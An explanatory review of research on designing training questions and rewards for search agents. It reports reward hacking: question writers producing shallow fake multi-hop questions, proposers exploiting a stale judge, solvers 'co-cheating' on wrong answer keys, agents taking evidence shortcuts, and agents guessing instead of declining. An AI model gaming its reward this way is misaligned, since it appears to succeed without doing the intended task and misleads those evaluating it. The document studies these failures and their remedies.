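If a solver used to screen questions has a better search engine than the agent in training, it may let through questions that the agent cannot answer. *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for this. Its agent searches with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, so it works poorly when a question and the relevant document use different words.

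They began by finding questions that their model struggled with. After training it on MuSiQue, they had it attempt each question five times and scored the answers by F1, the measure of word overlap. They then ranked the questions by

Score(q) = mean F1 − variance of F1

and took the 10,000 with the lowest scores. The variance term moves questions with unstable results down the ranking. A model that answers perfectly once and scores zero four times has a mean of 0.2 and a sample variance of 0.2, so the question's score is 0, the same as if all five attempts had failed.

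Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new and different question from the documents behind each of these. To check a new question, Gemini answered it twice, once from the source documents and once from the 40 documents that BM25 ranked highest. Goel and colleagues kept the question if the two answers agreed closely enough:

F1(answer from the source, answer from BM25's documents) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that they chose. During training, the agent sees only five documents per search and can search five times, so it never sees more than 25. Goel and colleagues argue that this puts the surviving questions at an intermediate difficulty, because the evidence is within reach of BM25 but the agent has to search precisely to find it.

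The check is better at removing impossible questions than easy ones. A question passes if the five highest-ranked documents contain all the evidence, although one search is then enough to answer it. The check may even favour these questions over real multi-hop ones. In a multi-hop question, a later document may share few words with the question because it is about someone the question doesn't name. BM25 would rank that document low, so the check could reject a question that the agent would have solved by finding the name first.

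Gemini's prompt also includes a fixed reply to give if the documents don't contain the answer. Two such replies would match perfectly, so a builder using this check has to exclude these cases separately.

Even so, the check seems to have been worthwhile, since a model trained on a mixture that included unchecked questions did worse than one whose new questions had all passed. But a model trained only on new questions that had passed made no progress, so being answerable with BM25 didn't make them a good training set on their own.

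### Another solver, another result

Goel and colleagues matched the search engine to the one used in training, but a trial's result also depends on the model. On the same 200 OpenSeeker questions, with the same retrieval budget, Qwen3.5-397B made 84.7 calls per successful attempt and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 50.2. A threshold of 30 calls would flag different drafts depending on the solver, and a dataset's figure means little unless the solver is named. Some datasets also changed rank between the two solvers, although FORT stayed first for calls and hit time.

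Averages over successful attempts also leave out the questions the solver found hardest. Deng and colleagues report that failed attempts took 169.5 calls on average, compared with 135.2 for successful ones. Suppose half the questions in a dataset take 10 calls and the other half take 100. A weak solver that answers only the first half will average 10 calls per success, and a strong one that answers everything will average 55, so the same dataset looks harder with the stronger solver.

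This matters most for a dataset like DeepResearch-9K, where Qwen3.5-397B failed on about half the questions. The hit time of 3.4 covers only the half it solved. The rest could be excellent questions that require long searches, questions with wrong answer keys, or a mixture, and the three measures can't distinguish between these cases.

A trial also exposes only the shortcuts that the solver takes. If the solver misses a revealing page, the builder may approve the question, and the agent in training may find that page after a few hundred attempts at similar questions. Repeating the trials with the agent as it improves would catch some of these cases. Xu and colleagues kept their solver fixed but suggest training the question writer and the search agent together.

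## What goes wrong when the question writer is trained too?

In SAGE, a question writer revised its drafts after seeing a solver's attempts, but neither model was trained in the process. Self-evolving training trains both a proposer, which writes questions, and a solver, which answers them by searching. The proposer earns reward when its questions challenge the solver, so it has to write harder ones as the solver improves. The hope is that the questions keep pace with the solver without people writing any of them. But the proposer learns whatever raises its reward, just as a search agent does.

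### How Dr. Zero works

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that several later projects build on. Its proposer and solver begin as copies of the same language model, and their only outside source of knowledge is a search engine over Wikipedia.

1. The proposer receives a Wikipedia passage, called the seed passage, and a number of hops from one to four. For a question with h hops, the prompt demands exactly h − 1 searches, each building on the one before.
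2. The proposer writes a question and an answer, and this answer becomes the answer key.
3. The solver, which doesn't see the seed passage, attempts the question five times.
4. The program rewards the proposer according to how many attempts match the key.
5. After 50 training steps, the proposer writes a fresh batch of questions, and the solver trains on them for 50 steps with an outcome reward. The cycle runs three times.

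If k of n attempts match the key, the proposer's reward for difficulty is

(n − k)/(n − 1) when 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise

with up to half a point more for correct formatting. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels*, use 4a(1 − a) instead, where a is the share of attempts that match.

| Matching attempts out of five | Dr. Zero's reward | Luo and colleagues' reward |
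|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Neither formula rewards a question that the solver always fails, because such a question may be faulty, as Luo and colleagues point out. But the question with two botanists, where one attempt in eight matched the answer key, would still earn the maximum of 1 from Dr. Zero's formula and 0.44 from the other.

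Yue and colleagues tried a reward that peaks at 50% and found it slightly worse after one round, averaging 29.5% on seven test sets against 30.4%. The whole difference comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The reward that peaks at 50% was marginally ahead on the other six sets, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either reward.

After training, a 3-billion-parameter solver averaged 32.6%, almost the same as Search-R1's 32.7%, even though Search-R1 had trained on questions with human-made answer keys. The 7-billion-parameter solver reached 37.2% after two rounds, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, then fell to 36.0% in the third. Yue and colleagues left reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the intended task) to future work.

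### Multi-hop in name only

In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) reran Dr. Zero with two models and examined the 33,923 questions that each proposer wrote. The table covers the questions labeled as having two to four hops.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20,201 | 20,321 |
| Proposer made no search | 99.995% | 84.7% |
| Answer appears in the seed passage | 96.4% | 83.9% |

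With the smaller model, the proposer used search when writing only one of the 20,201 questions. Some questions labeled as multi-hop have their answers in the seed passage. One "three-hop" question is "What is the fundamental group of a topological group G?" The answer is listed as "Abelian", and the passage states that this group is abelian. A "two-hop" question asks at what speeds the Arriflex D-20 camera can run, which the passage gives as 1 to 60 frames per second. A "four-hop" question asks where an Australian battalion landed during the invasion of Lae, which the passage gives as Red Beach.

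The difficulty reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, not on how many lookups a question needs. The solver has to find the right passage among about 21 million, seeing three per query, so it may fail four times out of five on a question that needs a single lookup. An obscure one-hop question can earn as much reward as a real four-hop one and is much easier to write. Dr. Zero also compares each question's reward only with the rewards of questions that have the same hop label. This saves computation, but once nearly every "four-hop" question needs only one lookup, a one-hop question is at no disadvantage in its group.

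The proposer may not have learned this habit from the reward. In *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an untrained 9-billion-parameter model wrote 10,000 questions from a plain prompt. A judging model classed 47.1% as multi-hop in appearance only, 28.7% as invalid and 24.2% as truly multi-hop. At the least, rewarding difficulty fails to correct a tendency that models already have.

It may also let questions become shallower. Tan and colleagues trained one model in both roles and tracked the number of different queries in the shortest successful attempt at each question. With a reward based on success rate, this number first rose, then settled at two or three as the solver improved. They therefore tried a reward based on the number itself. For questions that the solver answers in some but not all of its eight attempts, it is

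0.2 + 0.8 × min(h_min/10, 1)

where h_min is the number of queries in the shortest successful attempt. Under this reward, h_min stayed between eight and ten. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 30.1% before training, 45.2% after training with the success-rate reward and 52.9% with the depth reward. Even the flawed version taught the model a good deal, so shallow questions are wasteful rather than useless.

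The full SearchMaster system reached 60.2%. It also made the proposer build an explicit chain of evidence before writing, and it penalised opening too many documents per search. Without the penalty, the model increasingly reopened pages it had already seen.

### Rewarding the need for evidence

Qian and colleagues drop difficulty from the reward. Their system, Dr. Free, starts from a chain of one to three facts in a knowledge graph, with a Wikipedia passage for each entity. The last entity in the chain is the answer. The proposer receives the chain, the passages and the answer, and only has to word the question, without searching.

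The reward depends on how probable a language model finds the answer when it reads different texts. For a question q, an answer A made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, and a text c, the measure is the average log-probability per token:

ℓ(A | q, c) = (1/|A|) × Σ log π(aₜ | q, c, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model that acts as judge. It doesn't have to write an answer, because the program feeds it the recorded one and reads off the probabilities in a single pass. The gain of a multi-hop question is then

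g = ℓ(A | q, all passages) − max ℓ(A | q, b), over every b in B

where B is the set of shortcut contexts:

- no text at all, as in a closed-book filter
- the seed passage alone
- the results of one search that uses the question as its query
- each of the other passages in the chain, one at a time

A question has a positive gain only if the answer is more probable given all the evidence than given any of these. The reward is 3 × tanh(max(0, g)/3), where g is the gain. It is zero when the gain is negative and approaches 3 as the gain grows. The question writer earns this reward only if the question is also well formed, its answer matches the end of the chain, and that answer appears in a passage other than the seed. MuSiQue used a similar comparison to reject questions, whereas Dr. Free uses it to train the question writer.

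Two published cases show what the comparisons do.

| Ends of the chain | Shortcut in question | Gain if B omits it | Gain with all of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Ontario → Saint Lawrence | Seed passage alone | +1.422 | −0.953 |
| Hypatima → Macquarie River | Any single passage | +9.754 | −0.117 |

In the Lake Ontario case, each token of the answer is about e^1.422 ≈ 4.1 times as probable with all the passages as with the best shortcut other than the seed passage. If B left out the seed passage, the question would earn a reward of about 1.32. But the seed passage alone makes the answer more probable than all the passages together do, so the gain is negative and the reward is zero.

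The second case, which starts from a genus of moths, is more extreme. Its gain of 9.754 corresponds to a factor of about 17,000 per token and would earn 2.99, almost the maximum. But one passage alone supports the answer slightly better than the whole set does, perhaps because the other passages distract the judge. A very large gain can therefore occur simply because the comparison omits the strongest shortcut.

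The resulting solvers improved mainly on multi-hop questions.

| Test set | Dr. Zero, 3B | Dr. Free, 3B | Dr. Zero, 7B | Dr. Free, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 39.7% | 38.0% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| HotpotQA | 29.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 38.7% |
| MuSiQue | 9.1% | 17.2% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| Bamboogle | 20.0% | 34.4% | 36.0% | 42.4% |
| Average of all seven sets | 32.6% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

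Part of the improvement comes from the ready-made chains. When Qian and colleagues kept the chains but went back to the difficulty reward, the smaller solver averaged 34.3%. Using both rewards gave 34.0%, so adding the difficulty reward seems to have cancelled the new reward's benefit.

GPT-4o also tried to answer 100 questions from each system with restricted evidence. A single passage was enough for 88% of Dr. Zero's questions and 5% of Dr. Free's. Dr. Free's reward penalises these shortcuts, so a low figure is to be expected. The set B doesn't include pairs of passages, for instance, though two passages from a longer chain could be enough to answer a question.

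Dropping the solver's attempts and the proposer's searches also saves time. Fifty training steps for the 3-billion-parameter proposer took 0.82 hours instead of 7.88, and across five models the proposer trained 7.4 to 9.6 times as fast. A complete round for the 3-billion-parameter model, including solver training and evaluation, was only about 2.6 times as fast.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

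A question can require every passage and still have a wrong answer key. In Dr. Zero, the proposer writes the key, and the solver's training treats that key as correct. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Dr. Zero with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters and saved each source document, key and set of five attempts. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct answers from the documents. It reached a verdict in about 86% of cases, and its verdicts did not affect training.

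In the first round, 0.4% of the smaller solver's attempts and 0.3% of the larger one's matched a wrong answer key. By the third round, the shares were 6.1% and 8.8%. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating, although it requires no intention or coordination.

The effect on the training signal follows from simple counting. Let A be the share of attempts that match the key and T the share that are actually correct. Let F be the share that match a wrong key, and L the share that are correct but go unrewarded because the key is wrong. Attempts that are correct and match the key count toward both A and T, so

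A − T = F − L

In the third round, the smaller solver had F = 6.1% and L = 2.0%. It matched the key in 71.0% of attempts but was correct in only 66.9%. The larger solver matched the key in 75.2% of attempts and was correct in 68.9%. At first, wrong keys mostly left correct answers unrewarded, but later they mostly led to wrong answers being rewarded, which made progress inside the loop look better than it was.

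Suppose the proposer misreads a page about a lighthouse and records the year a new lamp was installed as the year the lighthouse opened. Four of the solver's attempts give the correct year, and one makes the same mistake. That single match earns the proposer the full difficulty reward, and it is the only attempt that training reinforces in the solver. When the proposer later writes another question from that page with the same mistake, the solver is more likely to make it too.

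### Checking the key or changing the scorer

Multi-sample verification checks each key before training on it. The model answers every new question three times with the source document and three times without it. If each group has a majority answer and the two agree, the question enters training with that answer as its key. Six answers from one model can easily share a mistake, and the check lowered false agreement only slightly, from 6.1% to 5.7% for the smaller model and from 8.8% to 7.2% for the larger, while nearly doubling the computation.

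The check also tends to reject hard questions. If the model finds the correct answer 20% of the time without the document, the chance of two or more correct answers out of three is about 10%. Most such questions would therefore fail the check, even though Dr. Zero's reward favours them.

CrossFit, the main remedy in *False Frontiers*, changes which solver scores the proposer's questions. It divides the source documents into two halves and trains an extra solver on questions from each, then has each extra solver score the questions from the other half. A solver that learned the wrong year from the lighthouse page therefore never scores questions about that page. The main solver still trains on all the questions, and the two extra solvers are used only to provide the proposer's reward.

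| After three rounds | Dr. Zero | Verification | CrossFit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False agreement, 4B | 6.1% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| False agreement, 9B | 8.8% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Correct keys, 4B | 74.7% | 74.7% | 81.9% | 84.3% |
| Correct keys, 9B | 73.7% | 77.0% | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| Average test score, 4B | 40.0% | 40.7% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| Average test score, 9B | 42.8% | 43.6% | 51.2% | 51.5% |

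CrossFit raised test scores by 8.8 and 8.4 points over Dr. Zero. This is a large gain, given that false agreement fell by three to five points and Dr. Zero had improved on the untrained models by less than two. More accurate answer keys probably helped, but adding verification made the keys even more accurate and raised scores by only 0.3 points. The proposer may also have written more useful questions once it could no longer earn reward from shared mistakes.

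Chen and colleagues tested which part of CrossFit matters by keeping 3,000 questions and their answer keys fixed and changing only the solver that scored them.

| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The main solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate solver, same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A separate solver, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
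| A separate solver, split by document | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A second solver doesn't help if it has trained on questions from the same documents. Splitting the questions at random doesn't prevent this, because questions from one page end up in both halves. In the full training runs, 3.0% and 3.7% of false agreement remained even with the split by document. Both solvers inherit mistakes from the same original model, and different pages can repeat the same error.

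CrossFit doesn't address Dr. Zero's other weakness. The Red Beach question has a correct answer key, so a solver trained on other documents would score it without detecting that it needs only one lookup. Dr. Free takes its answer keys from a knowledge graph, which should prevent many of the proposer's misreadings, but Qian and colleagues didn't measure false agreement.

### Designing the proposer's reward

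Training the question writer means designing a second reward. If that reward doesn't penalize one kind of shortcut, the question writer can learn to write more questions that contain it. This may do more damage than a filter that fails to catch the same shortcut, which only lets some bad questions through.

Dr. Free's ablations fit this account. With the full set of comparisons, the smaller solver averaged 37.5%. Leaving out the seed passage lowered this to 31.6%, leaving out single passages to 32.1%, and leaving out the closed-book comparison to 33.0%. All three are below the 34.3% that the crude difficulty reward achieved with the same chains. Leaving out the one-search comparison had the smallest effect, lowering the average to 36.0%.

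The proposer can also learn to exploit the judge. After each round, Dr. Free normally replaces its judge with the latest solver. When Qian and colleagues kept the original judge for a second round, the solver's training reward was higher, but its score on held-out questions fell from 36.3% to 24.3%. With the updated judge, the held-out score barely changed, from 37.8% to 37.3%. They suggest that the proposer had learned to write questions that suited the old judge but were too easy to teach the solver much.

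*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the filter that decides which tasks enter training matters more than the reward. In its experiments, a model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. Accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% when the filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. The gain held even when the solver's reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested.

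*False Frontiers* seems to show the opposite, since filtering helped little there and a different scorer helped a lot. The quality of the filter probably explains the difference. Running a program establishes what it prints, whereas multi-sample verification just asks the same model again. Search questions have no equivalent of a Python interpreter, so their builders need another source of independent checks. *Questioning the Questions* (2026), which studies reasoning models, uses a stronger model for this. GPT-5.6 Sol labels a sample of generated questions as valid or invalid, and the solver learns from those labels to reject invalid questions before the self-evolving rounds begin. Training then discourages the proposer from writing such questions, at least the kinds that the stronger model recognised.

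## How much do better questions achieve compared with a better reward?

Builders can keep shortcuts from earning reward by changing the questions, as most of the methods above do, or by changing the reward, which researchers call reward shaping. Most experiments measure the effect of changing one while holding the other fixed. Some show that a third factor, the collection of documents the agent searches, can matter as much as either.

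### What better questions add

Deng and colleagues compared FORT's questions with older ones by building four training sets of 3,000 recorded attempts each. Three sets came from a pool of six open datasets and averaged 30, 65 and 100 retrieval calls per attempt. The fourth came from FORT and also averaged 100. The teacher that produced the recordings, the search tools, the model being trained and the training procedure were the same for all four.

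| Source of the questions | Retrieval calls | Answer hit time | Answer-before-evidence rate | BrowseComp score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled open datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 8.7% | 55.7% |
| Pooled open datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 13.4% | 59.7% |
| Pooled open datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 16.1% | 60.7% |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 9.2% | 63.9% |

Longer recordings helped, but with diminishing returns. The first 35 extra calls added 4.0 points and the next 35 added 1.0. Switching to FORT's questions at the same number of calls added 3.2. The answer also appeared later in FORT's recordings, so the agent did more of its searching before seeing it, which may be why training on them helped more. This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because each score comes from a single run on a 1,266-question test and has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

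In a second experiment, they removed FORT's precautions in stages and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on recordings from each version. With every precaution, the model scored 61.9% on BrowseComp. Without seed cycles, long-tail entities and derived facts, it scored 58.1%. When they also dropped the variety of sources, the preference for unrevealing facts and the blurring of exact values, it scored 54.9%.

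That is a loss of 7.0 points, but successful attempts at the stripped-down questions also took only 30.7 calls instead of 92.3, and the solver's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0%. In the pooled datasets, going from 100 calls to 30 led to a loss of 5.0 points by itself. A builder with weaker questions could therefore probably recover part of the loss just by choosing longer recordings.

Both effects are small compared with the gain from FORT's full training, which raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 53.2% to 74.4% and a 35-billion-parameter model from 62.9% to 83.3%. Most of that gain probably came from imitating 40,000 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which itself scores 84.4%. Training on the same model's attempts at ordinary questions would also have produced much of the gain.

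These experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning. The agent copied a stronger model's successful attempts, so it had no chance to discover shortcuts itself. The results show that FORT's questions produce good recordings to imitate, but not what an agent trained with an outcome reward would learn to exploit in those questions.

In SAGE, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter agent that scored 32.3% on FRAMES, 6.1 points above Search-R1, the best result from an older training set. The rewards also differed, because Search-R1 required an exact match while a language model judged the new agent's answers. The fairer baseline is a model trained on MuSiQue with the language-model reward, which scored 25.0%.

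Training on SAGE's first drafts, before any revision, gave 29.0%, so 4.0 points of the 7.3-point gap came from switching to questions that a model had written by searching. Two rounds of feedback added the other 3.3 points. Both figures are imprecise because the test had only 300 questions. With Google Search, the SAGE-trained agent also did better on GAIA, a test of general assistants, scoring 24.0% against 15.6% for the MuSiQue-trained model. On BrowseComp, the scores were 2.6% and 2.1%, so better questions barely helped such a small model on such a hard test.

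A third round of feedback made the questions slightly harder and the agent worse.

| Rounds of feedback | Gemini's accuracy on the training questions | Agent on SAGE's own test questions | Agent on MuSiQue | Agent on FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 33.6% | 18.7% | 29.0% |
| 1 | 83.2% | 33.6% | 19.5% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 38.1% | 22.3% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 34.1% | 20.9% | 28.1% |

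Every training set had 20,000 questions, so the number of questions doesn't explain the fall. Reinforcement learning runs vary, so some of the fall may be chance, but the agent got worse on all three tests. Xu and colleagues conclude that builders have to balance how difficult questions are against what a model can learn from. The third round may also have kept more questions that were hard because they were unclear.

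In WebSailor-V2, Li and colleagues tried training a model directly on BrowseComp. It did substantially worse than a model trained on their synthetic questions, although they report no figures. They suspect that human-written questions are noisier and that BrowseComp has too few of them for a model to learn a general pattern. The questions may also have been too hard. Their finished agent scored 35.3% on BrowseComp, so a model training on those questions probably failed every attempt at many of them and learned nothing from those. After trying many training algorithms, they came to think that the data and a stable training environment matter more than the algorithm.

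### Rewarding every clue

One reason to change the reward is that obfuscating the questions may not be enough to prevent shortcuts. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents on DeepDive's already obfuscated questions and found that an outcome reward still led to shortcuts.

One question asks which body took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. The clues start with a charity that raises money for three health organisations, then lead to a hospital, a city known for its stone buildings, the city's bus station, a major highway, and a stretch of that highway that runs beside an international river and later became a separate road. After 21 rounds, the agent trained with an outcome reward gave the correct answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. However, it never identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and considered Ottawa and St. Paul as possibilities.

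Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a rubric reward, which gives credit for each clue that the agent resolves and documents.

1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single facts and replaces each unnamed thing with a placeholder, as in "E1 raises money for three health organisations". Each fact becomes a criterion.
2. After an attempt, a judging model reads the agent's final response, which must include an explanation with citations. A criterion stays in play only if the response names everything in it.
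3. The program gathers what the agent saw of the pages it cited, up to a limit of 20, and the judge decides whether this text supports each remaining criterion.
4. The program links criteria that mention the same thing. It keeps those that connect to the final answer, directly or through other criteria.

The rubric reward r is the number of criteria that survive all these checks divided by the total number of criteria. The full reward for an attempt is

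R = (1 − α) × O + α × O × (r / r_max)

where O is the outcome reward of 0 or 1, r_max is the highest rubric reward in the group of attempts, and α is 0.3. A wrong answer earns 0 however well the agent documents it. A correct answer earns 0.7 with no criteria met and 1 with the most criteria met in its group.

An attempt that takes a shortcut to the correct answer therefore still earns at least 70% of the full reward. If it meets a quarter as many criteria as the best attempt, its reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight attempts.

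| Attempts | Outcome reward | With rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: two correct by shortcut | +1.29 | +1.10 |
| Group 1: one correct and fully documented | +1.29 | +1.64 |
| Group 1: five wrong | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Group 2: six correct by shortcut | 0 | −0.58 |
| Group 2: two correct and fully documented | 0 | +1.73 |

In the first group, training still reinforces the shortcut, as it did with the simple search bonus earlier. In the second group, training discourages the shortcut because every attempt is correct and the shortcut attempts score below average. An attempt worth 0.775 can fall below the average only if at least seven of the eight answers are correct. So the rubric reward is strongest on questions the agent has nearly mastered, where an outcome reward gives it little or nothing to learn from.

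Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 832 recorded attempts, then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning with each reward. They limited training attempts to 64,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once). They tested the agents with that limit and with twice that limit.

| Training | BrowseComp, 64,000 tokens | BrowseComp, 128,000 tokens |
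|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| Followed by outcome reward | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Followed by rubric reward | 17.9% | 24.8% |

The outcome reward helped at the length used in training, but the agent gained little from extra length. The drop from 20.5% to 18.9% is small enough to be chance. The rubric-trained agent's 5.9-point lead over the outcome-trained agent is much harder to attribute to chance, especially as the rubric-trained agent also led on three other tests.

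The training records fit the explanation that the outcome reward favoured shortcuts. With the outcome reward, the number of tool calls per attempt fell, rose slightly and then fell again. With the rubric reward, it fell at first and then kept rising. Zhang and colleagues also examined BrowseComp questions that all three 30-billion-parameter agents had solved. These questions had 10.1 criteria on average, of which the fine-tuned agent fully met 4.5, the outcome-trained agent 4.0 and the rubric-trained agent 5.2. The rubric-trained agent's lead is to be expected because it trained on this measure, but even it documented only about half of what each question stated.

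The highway question reflects poorly on DeepDive, however, because its last two sentences probably identify the road by themselves. If so, they form what Deng and colleagues call an identifying subset, and an agent could ignore the rest. A builder could have blurred them. The experiment shows that a better reward can partly make up for weak questions, but it doesn't show how much the same reward would add to questions as carefully built as FORT's.

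The rubric reward also does not depend on the order in which an agent finds things. An agent that thinks of Cleopatra immediately can still get full credit by looking up the town, the conqueror and the naval battle afterwards. Part of the rise in tool calls may come from such checking.

### What a richer reward costs

A more detailed reward gives an agent more to exploit. When Zhang and colleagues removed the fourth step from the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, the agent learned to meet criteria with things that fitted a single fact but had no connection to its answer. Its BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Giving rubric credit to wrong answers as well as correct ones lowered the score to 13.3%, below the 14.1% the model scored before any reinforcement learning. The score also depended on the weight α. It was 13.0% when α was 0.1 and 17.0% when α was 0.5.

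The method also needs a model to judge every attempt. In a manual check of ten attempts, the judge was right about 97.7% of the named things and 95.1% of the criteria. The questions must also contain several clues, because the criteria come from splitting up the clues. A question such as "Who founded the Corran Hill Observatory?" would produce only one criterion, so the rubric reward would add almost nothing.

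A reward aimed at memory needs a different kind of detector. In Search-G1, Cheng and colleagues train two small predictors that read the model's internal state. One estimates b, the chance that the model could answer the question without searching. The other estimates d, the chance that its answer would change if the retrieved text disappeared. A correct answer after searching earns

1 + λ × d × (1 − b) − cost

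where λ sets the size of the bonus and the cost applies only to attempts with more than one search. If the model recalled the answer and then searched for show, d should be low, so it gets little bonus. A correct answer without any search earns a bonus that grows with b instead.

On Natural Questions, an older dataset of the kind Search-R1 used, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 51.2%, against 41.7% for an agent trained with a reward close to Search-R1's. It made 1.9 searches per question instead of 3.1. But the predictors go out of date as the model learns. By training step 150, fixed predictors were little better than chance, so Cheng and colleagues retrain them every 25 steps. Like the simple search bonus, this reward still reinforces remembered answers when most other attempts fail. A closed-book filter has neither problem, but it discards any question the model can answer from memory.

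We can't tell from the published scores whether better questions achieve more than a better reward, because the two trained models differed in other ways that could easily outweigh the effect of either. FORT and the rubric reward were both tried on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, which reached 77.2% on BrowseComp after FORT's training and 24.8% after Zhang and colleagues'. But the FORT version learned from 40,000 recordings by a much stronger teacher, and it could restart with an empty context up to five times per question.

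### When the documents matter more than the reward

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, removed differences of this kind by training every agent on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar collection, 2WikiMultihopQA. They compared Search-R1's plain outcome reward with three methods that give separate credit to individual steps:

- GiGPO compares the actions that different attempts took from similar points.
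- IGPO rewards a search for making the correct answer more probable to the model.
- Tree-GRPO splits attempts into branches partway through and compares the branches.

The table shows the average share of exact matches across five test sets. Each row pairs a model with a format for calling the search tool.

| Model and format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes format | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
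| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes format | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 format | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 format | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model, Search-R1 format | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |
| Average | 44.4% | 44.4% | 38.7% | 42.6% |

The outcome reward did best in three of the five settings, but by less than a point in two of them, and on average it only tied with GiGPO. This suggests that the more complicated methods brought no reliable benefit. For Qwen3-8B with the outcome reward, changing the format of the tool calls made a difference of seven points, more than most changes of method did.

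Step-level credit changed how the agents searched. GiGPO's agent wrote better queries than the untrained model, finding 49.6% of the supporting documents compared with 40.0%, but it searched less often. IGPO's agent searched most, and 40% of what it retrieved repeated earlier results. Zhao and colleagues argue that a strong hint about how to search well can improve one habit while worsening another.

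This doesn't contradict the rubric results, because none of the three methods checks whether the agent resolved every clue, and the questions were much shorter. Agents could search only four times in these runs, and Zhao and colleagues note that eight searches are nearly always enough for such questions. A reward for thoroughness adds little when a question takes two lookups, but it may be more useful when an attempt takes 40 rounds.

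The document collection had a larger effect. Search-R1 and many later projects use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and Zhao and colleagues found that 295,331 of the supporting documents listed for the three question collections were missing from it. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 lacked evidence that the agent needed. These questions could have harmed training, because the agent trained with the outcome reward answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. It would have learned nothing from them if it had failed every attempt.

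For 831 of those questions, every attempt in the group was correct, so they produced no update. The other 866, nearly 10% of the training set, had a mixture of correct and wrong attempts, so training reinforced answers the agent had reached without the intended evidence. Zhao and colleagues attribute these answers largely to memory. Other pages may have supported some of them, and HotpotQA also contains yes-or-no questions, which an agent can guess correctly half the time. The step-level methods had the same problem, with between 698 and 890 such questions each.

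Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the methods. A closed-book filter would have caught many of the same questions.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained all four agents without the 3,321 questions. This comes closest to an experiment that varies questions and reward together.

| Trained on the remaining 5,679 questions | With the original collection | With the completed collection |
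|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 45.8% | 46.1% |
| GiGPO | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| IGPO | 46.8% | 47.9% |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.9% | 44.0% |

Once the faulty questions were removed, the choice of training collection made little difference. The best method also changed, from the outcome reward on all 9,000 questions with the completed collection to IGPO on the filtered questions. The margins are small, but the change suggests that a ranking of rewards on one question set may not hold on another.

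However, the filter removed questions without evidence, not questions with shortcuts. None of the experiments described here trains agents on all four combinations of weak or shortcut-resistant questions with an outcome or rubric reward. Better questions and a better reward each add a few points separately, but these gains might add up when combined, or they might largely come from blocking the same shortcuts.

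### Exploits that harder questions leave in place

Some ways of earning reward, such as guessing when the evidence is missing, have little to do with how a question is built. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *ECHOSPEC*, gave agents questions after deleting the pages that supported the answer, so the right response was to decline. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model declined 47% of the time. After 100 steps of training with Search-R1's exact-match reward, it declined 3% to 14% of the time, depending on the run.

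The arithmetic makes this almost inevitable. An exact-match reward gives 0 both for a wrong answer and for declining, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the agent is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

which is positive only when p > λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0, the threshold is zero. With λ = 0.1, the value that Yang and colleagues use, the agent should answer when it is more than about 9% sure. A harder question lowers p, but without a penalty it never makes guessing worse than declining.

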